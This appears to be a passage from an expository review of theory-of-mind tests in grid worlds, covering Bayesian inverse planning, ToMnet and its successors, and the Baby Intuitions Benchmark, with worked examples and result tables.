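# Theory-of-Mind Tests in Grid Worlds: Do Learned Models Infer Intentions in New Situations?

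## What the tests ask, and how a goal can be inferred from a path

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. People rely on this ability all day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it, an onlooker concludes that the person is hungry.

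Computer scientists often use grid worlds to test whether machines can infer an agent's goals or beliefs. A grid world is a simulated map of cells in which agents move step by step among walls and objects. One agent, the actor, has a goal or belief that the map doesn't show. An observer, which may be a person, a hand-written model or a trained neural network, watches the actor and must work out that goal or belief. Working out an actor's goal from its actions is called intent inference.

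Grid worlds are convenient because a programmer can generate thousands of maps, knows each simulated actor's goal, and can move a single wall to see whether the observer's answer changes as it should. They also make it easy to misread a network's success. After training on many thousands of short walks, a network can predict the next one very well using a rule that has little to do with goals, such as "actors go to the nearest object". Researchers call this a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in training without the inference that the test should measure. Shortcuts and inference lead to different predictions only when the situation changes, so what a test can show depends largely on what its designers changed between training and testing.

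### The parts of a grid world

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple grid world in which the map is a rectangle, each cell corresponds to a state, and the actor can move up, down, left or right. Most studies need a slightly richer state that includes the positions of the walls, objects and actor at a given moment. Many also let the actor stay put. A transition rule specifies what each action does. The rule is usually deterministic, so the actor moves one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks the way. The actor collects numerical rewards, typically a positive one for reaching an object and a small negative one for every step.

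Textbooks treat the reward as part of the world, but *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) treats it as part of the actor, which suits the problem well. A world consists only of a set of states, a set of actions and the transition probabilities. Each actor has its own reward function, discount factor (how much less a later reward counts than an early one), view of the world and policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). Two actors on the same map may therefore walk to different objects or see different amounts of their surroundings. The observer in these experiments sees the map and every move, but not the rewards or the policy.

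Under full view, the actor sees the whole map. Under partial view, it sees only some of the cells, perhaps those in its line of sight or within a few steps, and must act on what it has seen so far. A world the actor sees fully is called a Markov decision process, and one it sees partly is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. How much the observer sees is a separate choice. The observer can see the whole map while a wall blocks the actor's view, and much of the interest of these tests comes from this difference in what the two can see.

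### Goals, preferences and beliefs

In the simplest sense, a goal is a state of the world that the actor is trying to bring about now, such as standing on the red square. A preference is a ranking of the options that stays with the actor from one episode to the next. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead the actor to walk towards something. An actor that walks to the only object on the map reveals a goal but almost nothing about its preferences. To infer a preference, the observer needs to see the actor make a choice, preferably the same choice again with the objects in different places.

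The standard example is a 1998 study of infants by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, describes the study and presents a set of machine tests modelled on such work. In Woodward's study, infants of five and nine months repeatedly watched a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the reach to the left was closer to what they had seen before. Apparently they had taken the ball, rather than the left side, to be the goal of the reach.

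A belief is what the actor takes to be true about the world. When the actor can see the whole grid, its beliefs match the world, so the observer has no need to infer them. An actor that sees only part of the grid can have false beliefs, and it may reasonably walk to a place where its goal no longer is. To predict that walk, the observer has to track what the actor believes separately from what is actually on the grid.

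The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task from developmental psychology. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it its best-known form, which uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally missed the move and now has a false belief about where the marble is. A child who answers "the box" has reported the marble's actual location instead of where Sally will look. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children who had no developmental condition gave the right answer.

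Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. Mao and colleagues explain that these reality and memory questions guard against lucky answers, because a child who gets all three questions right has probably followed the story.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid-world version of the doll test. The actor prefers one kind of object, say a blue one, but has to visit another cell first. When it gets there, the program swaps the blue object with a different one, and the observer must predict whether the actor will head for the blue object's old location or its new one. The actor should go to the new location if the swap happened within its view, and to the old one otherwise. A test with only unseen swaps would be nearly useless, because an observer could pass it by always predicting the old location.

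### Running a planner backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Inferring her goal is an ill-posed problem because all three explanations fit her movements. An observer also needs prior assumptions about what people want and how they go about getting it.

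Inverse planning supplies those assumptions in the form of a planner. It means inferring the goal or belief under which an actor's observed actions would make sense as a plan. The observer takes each candidate goal in turn, computes how an actor with that goal would probably move on this map, and compares the result with the actual moves. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

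The term on the left is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the actions. The prior, P(goal), is its probability beforehand. The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the planner. For each action, the planner computes a value, Q, which is the total reward the actor can expect if it takes that action now and then follows the best route to the goal. If the only reward is −1 per step, Q is minus the number of steps on the route. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β × Q), which is called the softmax rule. The actor moves at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is high.

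Take a corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right. The actor stands in the middle, four steps from each, and can move only left or right. The observer considers both goals equally likely. Suppose the goal is A. A step to the left costs one and leaves three more to go, so its Q is −4. A step to the right costs one and leaves five, so its Q is −6. With β = 1, the probability of stepping left is

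exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

If the goal is B, a step to the left has a probability of about 0.12. The equal priors cancel, so one step to the left raises the probability that the goal is A from 0.50 to about 0.88. A second step to the left multiplies the odds by about 7.4 again and raises the probability to about 0.98.

If the actor is sloppier, with β = 0.1, the same first step gives A a probability of only about 0.55, and the second raises it to about 0.60. In general, the probability of A in this corridor is 1 / (1 + exp(−2βn)), where n is the number of steps towards A minus the number away from it, whatever the corridor's length. The sloppy actor must therefore take ten steps towards A before the observer is as sure as it was after one step by the careful actor. For the same path, the observer's confidence depends on the β it assumes, and an observer with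 the wrong β will be too sure or not sure enough even when it ranks the goals correctly.

Baker and colleagues note that a model with a high β fits shortest paths very well and noisy ones very badly, while a model with a low β fits nearly all paths moderately well. Their simplest model, in which the actor has one fixed goal, can explain the woman's turn only as noise. So they wrote two more versions, one in which the goal can change along the way and another in which the actor may have a subgoal.

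To compare these models with people, they showed 16 participants animations of a small circle moving through a grid 17 cells wide and nine high, with three marked goals and a wall. Each animation stopped partway, at a "judgment point", and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some of the 99 clips the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the circle went around a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally until it had passed the wall, because the route up to that point was essentially the shortest way to both. When a gap offered a quicker route to B but the circle still went around, people lowered their ratings of B well before the circle reached the end of the wall, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model with changeable goals fitted the ratings best and reproduced this effect.

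The gap example shows why inverse planning is attractive for unfamiliar scenes. When the map changes, rerunning the planner gives new likelihoods, so nobody has to collect examples of walls with gaps. However, a person has to supply the map, the available actions, their costs and a list of candidate goals. If the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule divides the probability among the wrong goals. Some later models relax part of this requirement. For example, a hierarchical Bayesian model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also infers some of the priors.

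### The food-truck experiments

In the 2009 study the actor could see everything, so there was no need to infer its beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) limited what the actor could see and asked people about its beliefs and desires together.

A hungry student leaves his office to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might be on campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it, goes round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A rule that takes an actor's goal to be whatever it walks towards could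 not produce that answer, because the Mexican truck never appears on the screen.

The model behind the study extends the corridor calculation by two links. Besides planning, it covers what the student can see from where he stands and how the sight changes what he believes:

P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

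The first factor is the softmax planner again. The second is rational updating, so a student who sees the Lebanese truck stops believing that the Mexican one is there. The third is geometry, which counts anything in an unbroken line of sight as seen. The last is the prior, which the researchers kept roughly uniform. They fitted β to the participants' ratings.

The first experiment varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path, which gave 78 scenes. The researchers excluded five that made no sense as rational behaviour. For the other 73, 16 participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had at first believed about the far spot. In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online knew the actor's tastes (Afghani over Burmese over Colombian) but could not see where the three carts stood, and had to infer this from 19 paths. Carts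 with Afghani or Burmese food might also be closed. In one path, the actor looks at the north spot, moves on until he can see the west one, then returns and eats at the north. People overwhelmingly put the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghani in the west and the Colombian in the east. The reasoning is roughly that he left the north spot to look for something better and would have gone on to check the east if his favourite could still have been there, so he must have found it closed in the west.

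Baker and colleagues measured success as the correlation between each model's output and the average human rating. They fitted the parameters on some scenes and tested them on others, and they ran three weaker models alongside the full one.

| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | any difference between belief and world | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
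| NoCost | the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | mental states altogether | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When results from the first experiment are averaged within seven broad types of scene, the full model's correlations with people's ratings rise to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. The fit is close, but the desire result rests on less variety than one would expect from 73 scenes, because people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes no longer correlated with people's desire ratings, though some correlation remained for beliefs.

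MotionHeuristic, in the bottom row of the table, is a set of linear weights on cues such as movement towards a truck. It did as well as the full model on initial beliefs, but its predictions bunched into two clusters, and it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second. The full model used the same machinery for both tasks. MotionHeuristic is a small, early example of a mapping from cues to answers that works on the task it was fitted to but has to be fitted again for another. The result is weak evidence against neural networks in general, since a linear rule on hand-picked cues is a poor substitute for one. The researchers suggested that deep networks might learn to approximate the full model's inferences quickly.

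Gandhi and colleagues point out that evaluations of this kind offered fewer than 100 sample episodes, too few for any method that has to learn from data. The inverse planner could manage with so few because it was built with the assumptions that walls block sight, that walking takes effort and that people head for what they like. A neural network starts without these assumptions and has to learn them from examples, and with only 73 examples it could memorise the answers instead. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict other agents. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

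The food-truck scores measure agreement with people's judgments, and the animated student had no real desires that those judgments could get right or wrong. A simulated actor does have a goal in the relevant sense, because a programmer gave it one or trained it to pursue one. So when researchers moved to generated data, they got a true answer for every episode as well as far more episodes.

### What can be new at test time

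Every serious test uses held-out material, which is kept out of training and used only for testing. But this material can still closely resemble the training material. If one program draws both the training maps and the test maps at random, the test maps will be new but not unusual. A stronger test includes a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in training and those in the test. Gandhi and colleagues criticized the ToMnet evaluation because its training and test episodes came from the same distribution, so the scores gave little idea of how flexible the network's predictions were.

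The mildest change is usually a new layout, where the walls and objects are in new places but the actor behaves as actors did in training. A network that has learned something like path-finding can often still predict the actor's moves, whether or not it represents goals.

The observer has to learn a new actor's preferences or habits quickly, so designers tend to provide familiarisation trials, which are short episodes of the same actor shown before the test episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues routinely gave their network unfamiliar actors, generally from the population it had trained on. An actor from a different population, such as one that moves far more erratically, is harder to learn about because the network's expectations about actors in general may also be wrong.

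A test involves a new belief when the actor is wrong about the world in a way that training did not cover. In the most extreme case, every actor in training knew where the object was, so the rule "the actor goes to where the object is" always held in training and first fails in the test.

New combinations of task elements are harder to notice, because each element is familiar. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, one set of training episodes shows an actor crossing the map to a single object, and another shows an actor choosing consistently between two objects right beside it. At test, the actor must cross the map to reach whichever of two objects it prefers. A network that has learned "walk to the object" and "pick the favourite nearby" as two separate rules has no rule for this case.

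Finally, when the observer also acts, as a teammate or a rival, a test can introduce a new partner. Agents that trained together may have developed conventions that outsiders don't share. The new partner also reacts to what the observer does, so the observer's mistakes can change the behaviour it is trying to predict.

### How researchers score an observer

The most direct measure is next-action accuracy. The observer predicts the actor's next move, and the experimenter counts how often the prediction is right, or how much probability the observer gave to the move that followed. This requires no labels beyond the recording, so it suits behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy or predict recorded actions directly. But it can greatly overstate how well an observer infers goals. In the solid-wall scenes of 2009, the routes to A and B coincided for most of the way, and an observer with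 no idea of the goal could have predicted nearly every step they shared.

Measuring goal accuracy partway through a path avoids that problem. The experimenter stops the episode early and has the model predict the goal. The stopping point matters because even an ideal observer can only guess just after the start, while on the last step before the goal a rule like "the nearest object" is enough to identify it. The informative stopping points are in between, especially where the actor passes up a shorter route to another object.

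Violation of expectation comes from infant research, where experimenters time how long a baby looks at each of two outcomes. In Gandhi and colleagues' version for machines, the observer sees eight familiarisation trials, then a plausible and an implausible ending. The implausible ending usually looks more like the earlier trials, as when the hand reaches left again but for the bear, so an observer that relies on appearances will find the plausible ending more surprising. The researchers measure the model's surprise by its largest prediction error at any single step, and count a success when that error is larger for the implausible ending. Guessing earns 50%, so a score of 55% is barely better than chance. Even a high score shows only that the model usually found the implausible ending less likely than the plausible one, and it may have given both almost no probability.

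Researchers can test language models through question answering, asking the Sally-Anne questions in words, sometimes with a picture or video of the grid. These questions can separate what the actor believes from what is true. However, a model that correctly answers "where will she look?" may still predict the next move incorrectly, and a familiar story may be easy because the training data included many versions of it.

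In the last method, the observer acts instead of answering questions. It has to help a partner, share information or beat a rival to some food, and the experimenter records the reward it earns. This test is the closest to how the ability would be used in practice, but its score is the hardest to interpret. The observer may earn a high reward by tracking what the other agent wants, or by following a routine that happens to work whatever the other agent wants.

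## ToMnet: a neural network trained to predict other agents

Baker and colleagues wrote into their planner how actors see, move and choose. Rabinowitz and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built ToMnet, a neural network meant to learn all of this from recorded behaviour, with no built-in model of how actors plan. They chose this approach because hand-written models get harder to build as actors and tasks become more complex, and because running a planner for every candidate goal is slow. A trained network does most of the computation during training and then makes each prediction in a single pass. Later researchers borrowed the design or used it as a baseline, including on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

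### From past episodes to a prediction

ToMnet first receives a few past episodes of one actor on different maps, with no label for the actor or its type. It then receives the first part of a new episode on another map and predicts what happens next. Three networks, trained together, each perform part of this task.

The character network takes the actor's past episodes as input. It receives each map as a stack of 11 × 11 grids, one for the walls, one for each object and one for the actor's position, with the action added at each step. The network turns each episode into a short list of numbers, usually two or eight, and in most of the experiments adds the lists together. The sum is the character embedding, which summarizes how the actor tends to behave. Because addition ignores order, the embedding can't show that an actor changed its habits between the first episode and the last.

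The mental-state network takes the character embedding and the current episode up to the step before the prediction. Its output has the same layout as the map, with 32 numbers for each cell, so it can record where the actor passed an object earlier in the episode.

The prediction network combines both summaries with the current map. It outputs a probability for each of the five actions and, for each object, the probability that the actor will take it before the episode ends. Its third output is a map of where the actor will spend its time, which researchers call a successor representation. For a cell s it is

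SR(s) = (1/Z) × Σₖ γᵏ × [1 if the actor is in s after k steps, otherwise 0]

where Z makes the values add up to one and γ sets how far ahead the map looks. ToMnet predicts three such maps. With γ = 0.5 only the next few steps matter much, while with γ = 0.99 nearly the whole episode counts.

Training adjusts ToMnet to reduce a loss, which is higher when its predictions are wrong or uncertain. For actions, the loss is −log of the probability that ToMnet gave to the move the actor then made. Neither summary has a training target of its own, so training shapes both in whatever way lowers the prediction losses. For all but the simplest experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet on two million batches of 16 examples, which matches the 32 million samples in Jara-Ettinger's calculation.

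### Learning a prior over actors

This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, because each training example is itself a small learning problem in which the network must predict an unfamiliar actor's behavior from a little of its past. After training, the network's weights stay fixed and hold what the training actors had in common, while the embedding is computed anew for each actor. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a Bayesian prior over actors and the embedding to the posterior, the updated belief about a particular actor.

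The comparison has a mathematical basis. Averaged over the training actors, the action loss is lowest when the network outputs

P(action | past) = Σ P(action | actor) × P(actor | past)

where the sum runs over all the actors that the training program can generate. (The current map belongs in every term, but leaving it out makes the formula easier to read.) To reach this minimum, the network must behave as if it weighed each possible actor by how well it fits the observed past, though it never lists them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general argument that meta-learning turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem. When Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on prediction and gambling tasks, the trained networks behaved like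 ideal Bayesian agents and even had a similar computational structure.

That result applies to actors and tasks drawn from the training distribution. The program that generates the training actors also determines the prior, so an actor it could never generate has a prior probability of zero. The loss doesn't directly constrain the network's predictions for such an actor. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats it as an open question whether neural networks can generally get close to the Bayesian solution, even within the training distribution.

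In ToMnet's first experiment the ideal answer was easy to calculate. Each actor ignored the map and chose among the five actions with its own fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter, α, that sets how evenly an actor spreads its choices. They called the actors drawn with one value of α a species. With α = 0.01, nearly every actor repeats a single action. With α = 3, most actors mix all five. Each ToMnet trained on 1,000 actors of one species, saw up to ten single moves by an actor, and predicted its first move on a new map. If the actor has made a given move n times in N observations, the ideal estimate that it will make that move next is

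(α + n) / (5α + N)

Before any observation, the ideal estimate for every action is a probability of 0.20. After one step to the left, the ideal estimate for another left step rises to 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, in the near-deterministic species and to 4/16, or 0.25, in the erratic one. ToMnet's predictions followed these ideal estimates closely.

Each observer predicted less accurately when the researchers tested it on species it had not trained on. The error was close to what the formula gives for an ideal observer with the wrong α. For example, after seeing an erratic actor step left once, an observer trained on near-deterministic actors gives a second left step a probability of 0.96 instead of the correct 0.25. This error is hard to fix with a better network because the observer's inference is already correct for the population it trained on.

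Training on both species together helped because the network learned to use the observations to tell them apart. If the two species are equally common, two identical moves in a row make the near-deterministic species about four times as likely as the erratic one, and two different moves make it about one-twentieth as likely. Mixing the species widened the prior, but only to cover the kinds of actors included in training.

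### Actors that plan

The next actors had goals. Each map had four objects and up to four walls, and an episode ended when the actor took an object. Each actor had its own rewards, drawn so that one object usually had nearly all the value. An actor lost 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The actors saw the whole map and planned by value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each cell's value until the values settle, which gives the best route.

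After a single past episode, ToMnet's predictions of the actor's next move, the object it would take and its route looked much like the actor's real behaviour. In a harder version, ToMnet received only single moves from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as the number of moves grew. With no past episodes, it still did better than chance, because any sensible actor leaves a corner, and one that can reach only a single object will take it. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, actors with different favourite objects landed in different regions of the plane. The network received no information about rewards, and the separation appeared even when the network was trained only to predict the next move.

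The researchers then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for 20% of the actors. No object was worth more than 1, so these actors generally went for the closest one. After an actor took a long path to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would choose orange again from any starting point on a new map. After an actor took a nearby green object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain and generally favoured whichever object was close. An inverse planner would make similar predictions, because a long path almost rules out a high step penalty, while a short one fits either a preference for green or a high penalty.

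### Actors trained by reinforcement learning

Value iteration produces regular behaviour, so to get less regular behaviour the researchers used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. These actors had to visit a subgoal and then take their preferred object. Taking any other object gave no reward and ended the episode. There were three species of actor. One was blind and received only its last action and reward. Another saw the 5 × 5 cells around it but had no memory. The third saw the same area and had a memory.

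ToMnet was trained on 120 of these actors and tested on another 120. Without species labels, it predicted that blind actors would keep walking until they hit a wall, that sighted actors without memory would take whatever object they came across, and that those with memory would explore and look for the subgoal. When the researchers restricted how much information the character embedding could carry, ToMnet also split the memoryless actors into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

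To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions of ToMnet with parts missing. Lower losses are better, and assigning equal probability to the five actions gives an action loss of 1.61.

| Parts used | Next action, training actors | Next action, new actors | Object taken, new actors | Future positions, new actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network alone | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
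| With character network | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% for the correct move, compared with 33% for the prediction network alone. Past episodes matter most for predicting the object, as expected for a lasting preference. The full network depends heavily on past episodes, and when the researchers gave it the character embedding of a different actor, its action loss rose to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing.

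### The false-belief test

In the grid-world version of the doll test, the objects had a 10% chance of changing places when the actor reached the subgoal. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 actors that had memory and a 5 × 5 window, and tested it on 40 others. They first built scenes by hand in which the actor would normally turn back from the subgoal to its preferred object. A swap within two cells of the actor made it much less likely to turn back, while a swap further away made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it saw every swap.

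They repeated the comparison on randomly generated maps, measuring how much a swap changed the actor's behaviour and how much ToMnet predicted it would change. Only swaps inside the window affected the actors' next moves. ToMnet predicted a less sharp cutoff, with distant swaps having some effect, but it correctly predicted that an actor with a false belief would change course later, after finding its object missing. When the actors had windows of different sizes, ToMnet inferred from past episodes roughly how far each could see. The researchers also trained a version to report the actors' beliefs directly, using beliefs supplied by the actors as labels.

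Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on recordings without swaps, and the curves for the false-belief test looked the same. This is the best evidence in the paper that the network can handle situations absent from its training, because no actor in those recordings had lost track of an object through a swap. They conclude that an observer can acquire an implicit grasp of false belief by watching competent actors with limited sight. A likely explanation is that the training actors often didn't know where things were. When their favourite object was outside the window they could see, they searched for it instead of walking straight there. A network can learn from such episodes that things an actor hasn't seen don't affect the actor's next move, and this carries over to swaps the actor doesn't see.

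Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the gap* that a network could also pass the test with a shortcut based on positions and distances. They don't claim that ToMnet used one, but the test's design makes this hard to rule out. The actor could see everything in a square window centred on it, even through walls. Whether it saw a swap therefore depended only on the swap's distance, so the rule "ignore changes more than two cells away" gives the same answers as working out what the actor saw. A test in which a wall hid a nearby swap would distinguish the two strategies.

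In a short paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, an open-source variant that leaves out the mental-state network, predicts one action at a time and trains on more varied maps. They report that it predicted paths accurately in their false-belief test, but give no accuracy figures. They attribute the result mostly to pattern recognition, helped by training data in which about 10% of the scenarios involved false beliefs. The original ToMnet showed the same pattern of predictions when it was trained without swaps, which removed those scenarios. This is evidence against their explanation in the case of the original ToMnet, but not against the distance rule.

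### How new the new actors were

ToMnet's action loss was almost the same for new actors as for training actors (0.73 against 0.72). For future positions, the full network's loss was slightly lower for the new actors (2.04 against 2.16). These results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear, because the new actors had the same designs, tasks and training method as the training actors. For each kind of actor, the researchers trained 33 networks from different random starting points, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and put ten in the training set and ten in the test set. They then made four versions of each by relabelling the objects, so that an actor that liked blue became one that liked pink. The 120 test actors therefore came from 30 trained networks.

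These experiments show that ToMnet can identify an unfamiliar individual from a familiar population, which is impressive given so few observations. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar populations. Only the experiment with random actors varied the population directly, and ToMnet's predictions got worse for unfamiliar populations. As Gandhi and colleagues' criticism implies, the maps for the planning and trained actors also came from the same generator in training and testing, so the observer never had to predict a familiar actor in an unfamiliar kind of map.

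### Changes in later networks

ToMnet's prediction network takes the character embedding, a summary of the actor's past behaviour, as one of its inputs and uses the same weights for every actor. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced Trait-ToM, which uses a second network to generate the weights and biases of two of the prediction network's layers from the character embedding. Each actor therefore gets its own mapping from situation to behaviour.

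The actors had to collect a key and reach a door of their preferred colour. Some searched at random, while others guessed where the object was, went to look and guessed again. The two search strategies, four colours and four window sizes combined to make 32 types of actor. The observer had to predict the actor's next action and its current intention, which was to find, go to or pick up something. During training, the observer received the actors' intentions as labels.

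Nguyen and colleagues also changed the order of training. ToMnet had always trained on a mixture of actors. They compared this with training the observer on one type of actor for 30,000 steps, then the next, without going back. The table gives the observer's percentage accuracy for intentions when it could see the whole map.

| Order of training | ToMnet, random searchers | Trait-ToM, random searchers | ToMnet, guessing searchers | Trait-ToM, guessing searchers |
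|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 88.1 | 91.0 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Guessing searchers first | 53.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Random searchers first | 36.6 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 54.6 |

Trait-ToM did better than ToMnet in every row, with the largest gains when random searchers came first in training. But training on one type at a time lowered both models' accuracy far more than the new design raised it. ToMnet lost more than half its accuracy on random searchers when they came first, probably because later training overwrote what it had learned about them. Both networks had trained on every type by the end, so the order of the training data can make even familiar actors hard to predict.

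The two models predicted forward moves equally well, but Trait-ToM predicted turns better. An observer can guess a forward move from the last few steps, whereas a turn depends more on the kind of actor. In a false-belief test with swaps, both models' predictions of how much the actor's future path would change correlated strongly with the actual change, at 0.936 for Trait-ToM and 0.929 for ToMnet with the smallest window. Swaps could also occur during training, so this result doesn't replicate ToMnet's harder test, in which training had no swaps.

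*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) tested whether a network could answer questions about more complex beliefs than those it was trained on. A small network learned to identify, almost perfectly, which container someone believes an object is in. Without further training, it was then tested on what one person believes another person believes. With three containers, where guessing scores 33%, its average accuracy was between 56% and 79%, depending on the setting. When the questions added another level of belief, its average accuracy was between 46% and 69%. Some of what the network had learned carried over to the new questions, but it answered them much less accurately than the original ones.

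Another change is to predict intentions from a fixed list. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked, a team cooking game. Its network trains on labels taken from the game and outputs a probability for each intention on the list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. These probabilities are easier to read and use than an embedding, but the method, like inverse planning, depends on someone listing the right candidates.

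## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark: familiar elements in new combinations

ToMnet was tested on actors that closely resembled its training actors, and on maps from the same generator as its training maps. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues at New York University built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to remove that resemblance in a controlled way. Its training set contains walls, objects, keys and actors with lasting preferences, and its test set combines these elements in ways that never occur in training.

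The benchmark covers only part of theory of mind. The observer has to infer what an actor wants, how it tends to move and why it takes a detour. The actors can see over the walls, so they never hold a false belief, and the designers left reasoning about beliefs for a later benchmark.

### How an episode works

An episode is a series of short silent videos, seen from above, in which plain geometric shapes move around a 10 × 10 grid. The shapes have no eyes or limbs, so an observer can tell the actor from the objects only by its movement. Each episode follows the violation-of-expectation format, with eight familiarisation trials and then an expected and an unexpected ending, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 pairs of endings for each of five tasks.

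The published scores use the largest single error as the measure of surprise. Other measures, such as the average error over all steps, consistently gave the networks lower scores.

An observer can score 50% by following a fixed rule instead of guessing. The designers built the pairs so that an actor's preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther away. If it is nearer in exactly half the episodes, an observer that always expects the actor to take the nearer object will be right in that half and wrong in the other. A score well below 50% shows that the observer has learned something systematic that leads it to expect the wrong ending.

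### The five tasks

The preference task is a grid-world version of Woodward's experiment with the ball and the bear. In every familiarisation trial, the actor starts from the same cell and walks to, say, a heart rather than a clover, and each object stays in roughly the same place. Before the test trial, the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the actor takes a new route to the heart. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual route and arrives at the clover.

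In the multi-agent task, the objects appear all over the map during familiarisation, and the actor always picks the same one. At test, either this actor or a newcomer walks to an object. In some pairs of endings, each walks to the object the original actor had always passed over. The observer knows nothing about the newcomer's preferences, so it should be more surprised when the original actor makes this choice. In other pairs, each walks to the object the original actor had always picked, and the original actor's choice should be less surprising than the newcomer's. Because both endings in a pair lead to the same object, an observer that ignores who is walking should score about 50%.

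In the inaccessible-goal task, familiarisation also shows an actor that consistently prefers one object. At test, the actor walks to the other object. In one ending, walls enclose the preferred object on all sides, which explains the choice. In the other, the actor could have reached the preferred object, so the choice is surprising.

The efficient-action task comes from a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped instead of going straight. In the benchmark, an actor walks around a wall to its object during familiarisation. At test, the wall has moved or disappeared, and the actor takes either an efficient path or an inefficient one. In the "path control" pairs, the inefficient path is the same one the actor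 took during familiarisation. In the "time control" pairs, the inefficient path takes as long as the efficient one, so the observer can't rely on duration.

Another set of pairs in this task includes an "irrational" actor, which walked the same curved paths during familiarisation with no wall in the way. At test, either this actor or an efficient one takes an inefficient path. According to the answer key, only the efficient actor's detour should be surprising.

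The instrumental-action task tests whether the observer understands that an action can be a means to an end. In each familiarisation trial, a green barrier surrounds the object. The actor fetches a key and puts it in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the actor walks to the object. Some test pairs have no barrier, and others have an "inconsequential" one that doesn't block the object. In both cases the actor should go straight to the object and ignore the key. In the "blocking barrier" pairs, the actor goes to the key in both endings, but the barrier stands between the actor and the object in only one of them.

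### What the training set contains and leaves out

The training set has 28,000 episodes, divided among four tasks.

| Training task | Episodes | What it shows | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 10,000 | An actor crosses the map to the only object | Two objects, or walls that move between trials |
| Preference without navigation | 10,000 | An actor keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it | The actor has to cross the map to its favourite |
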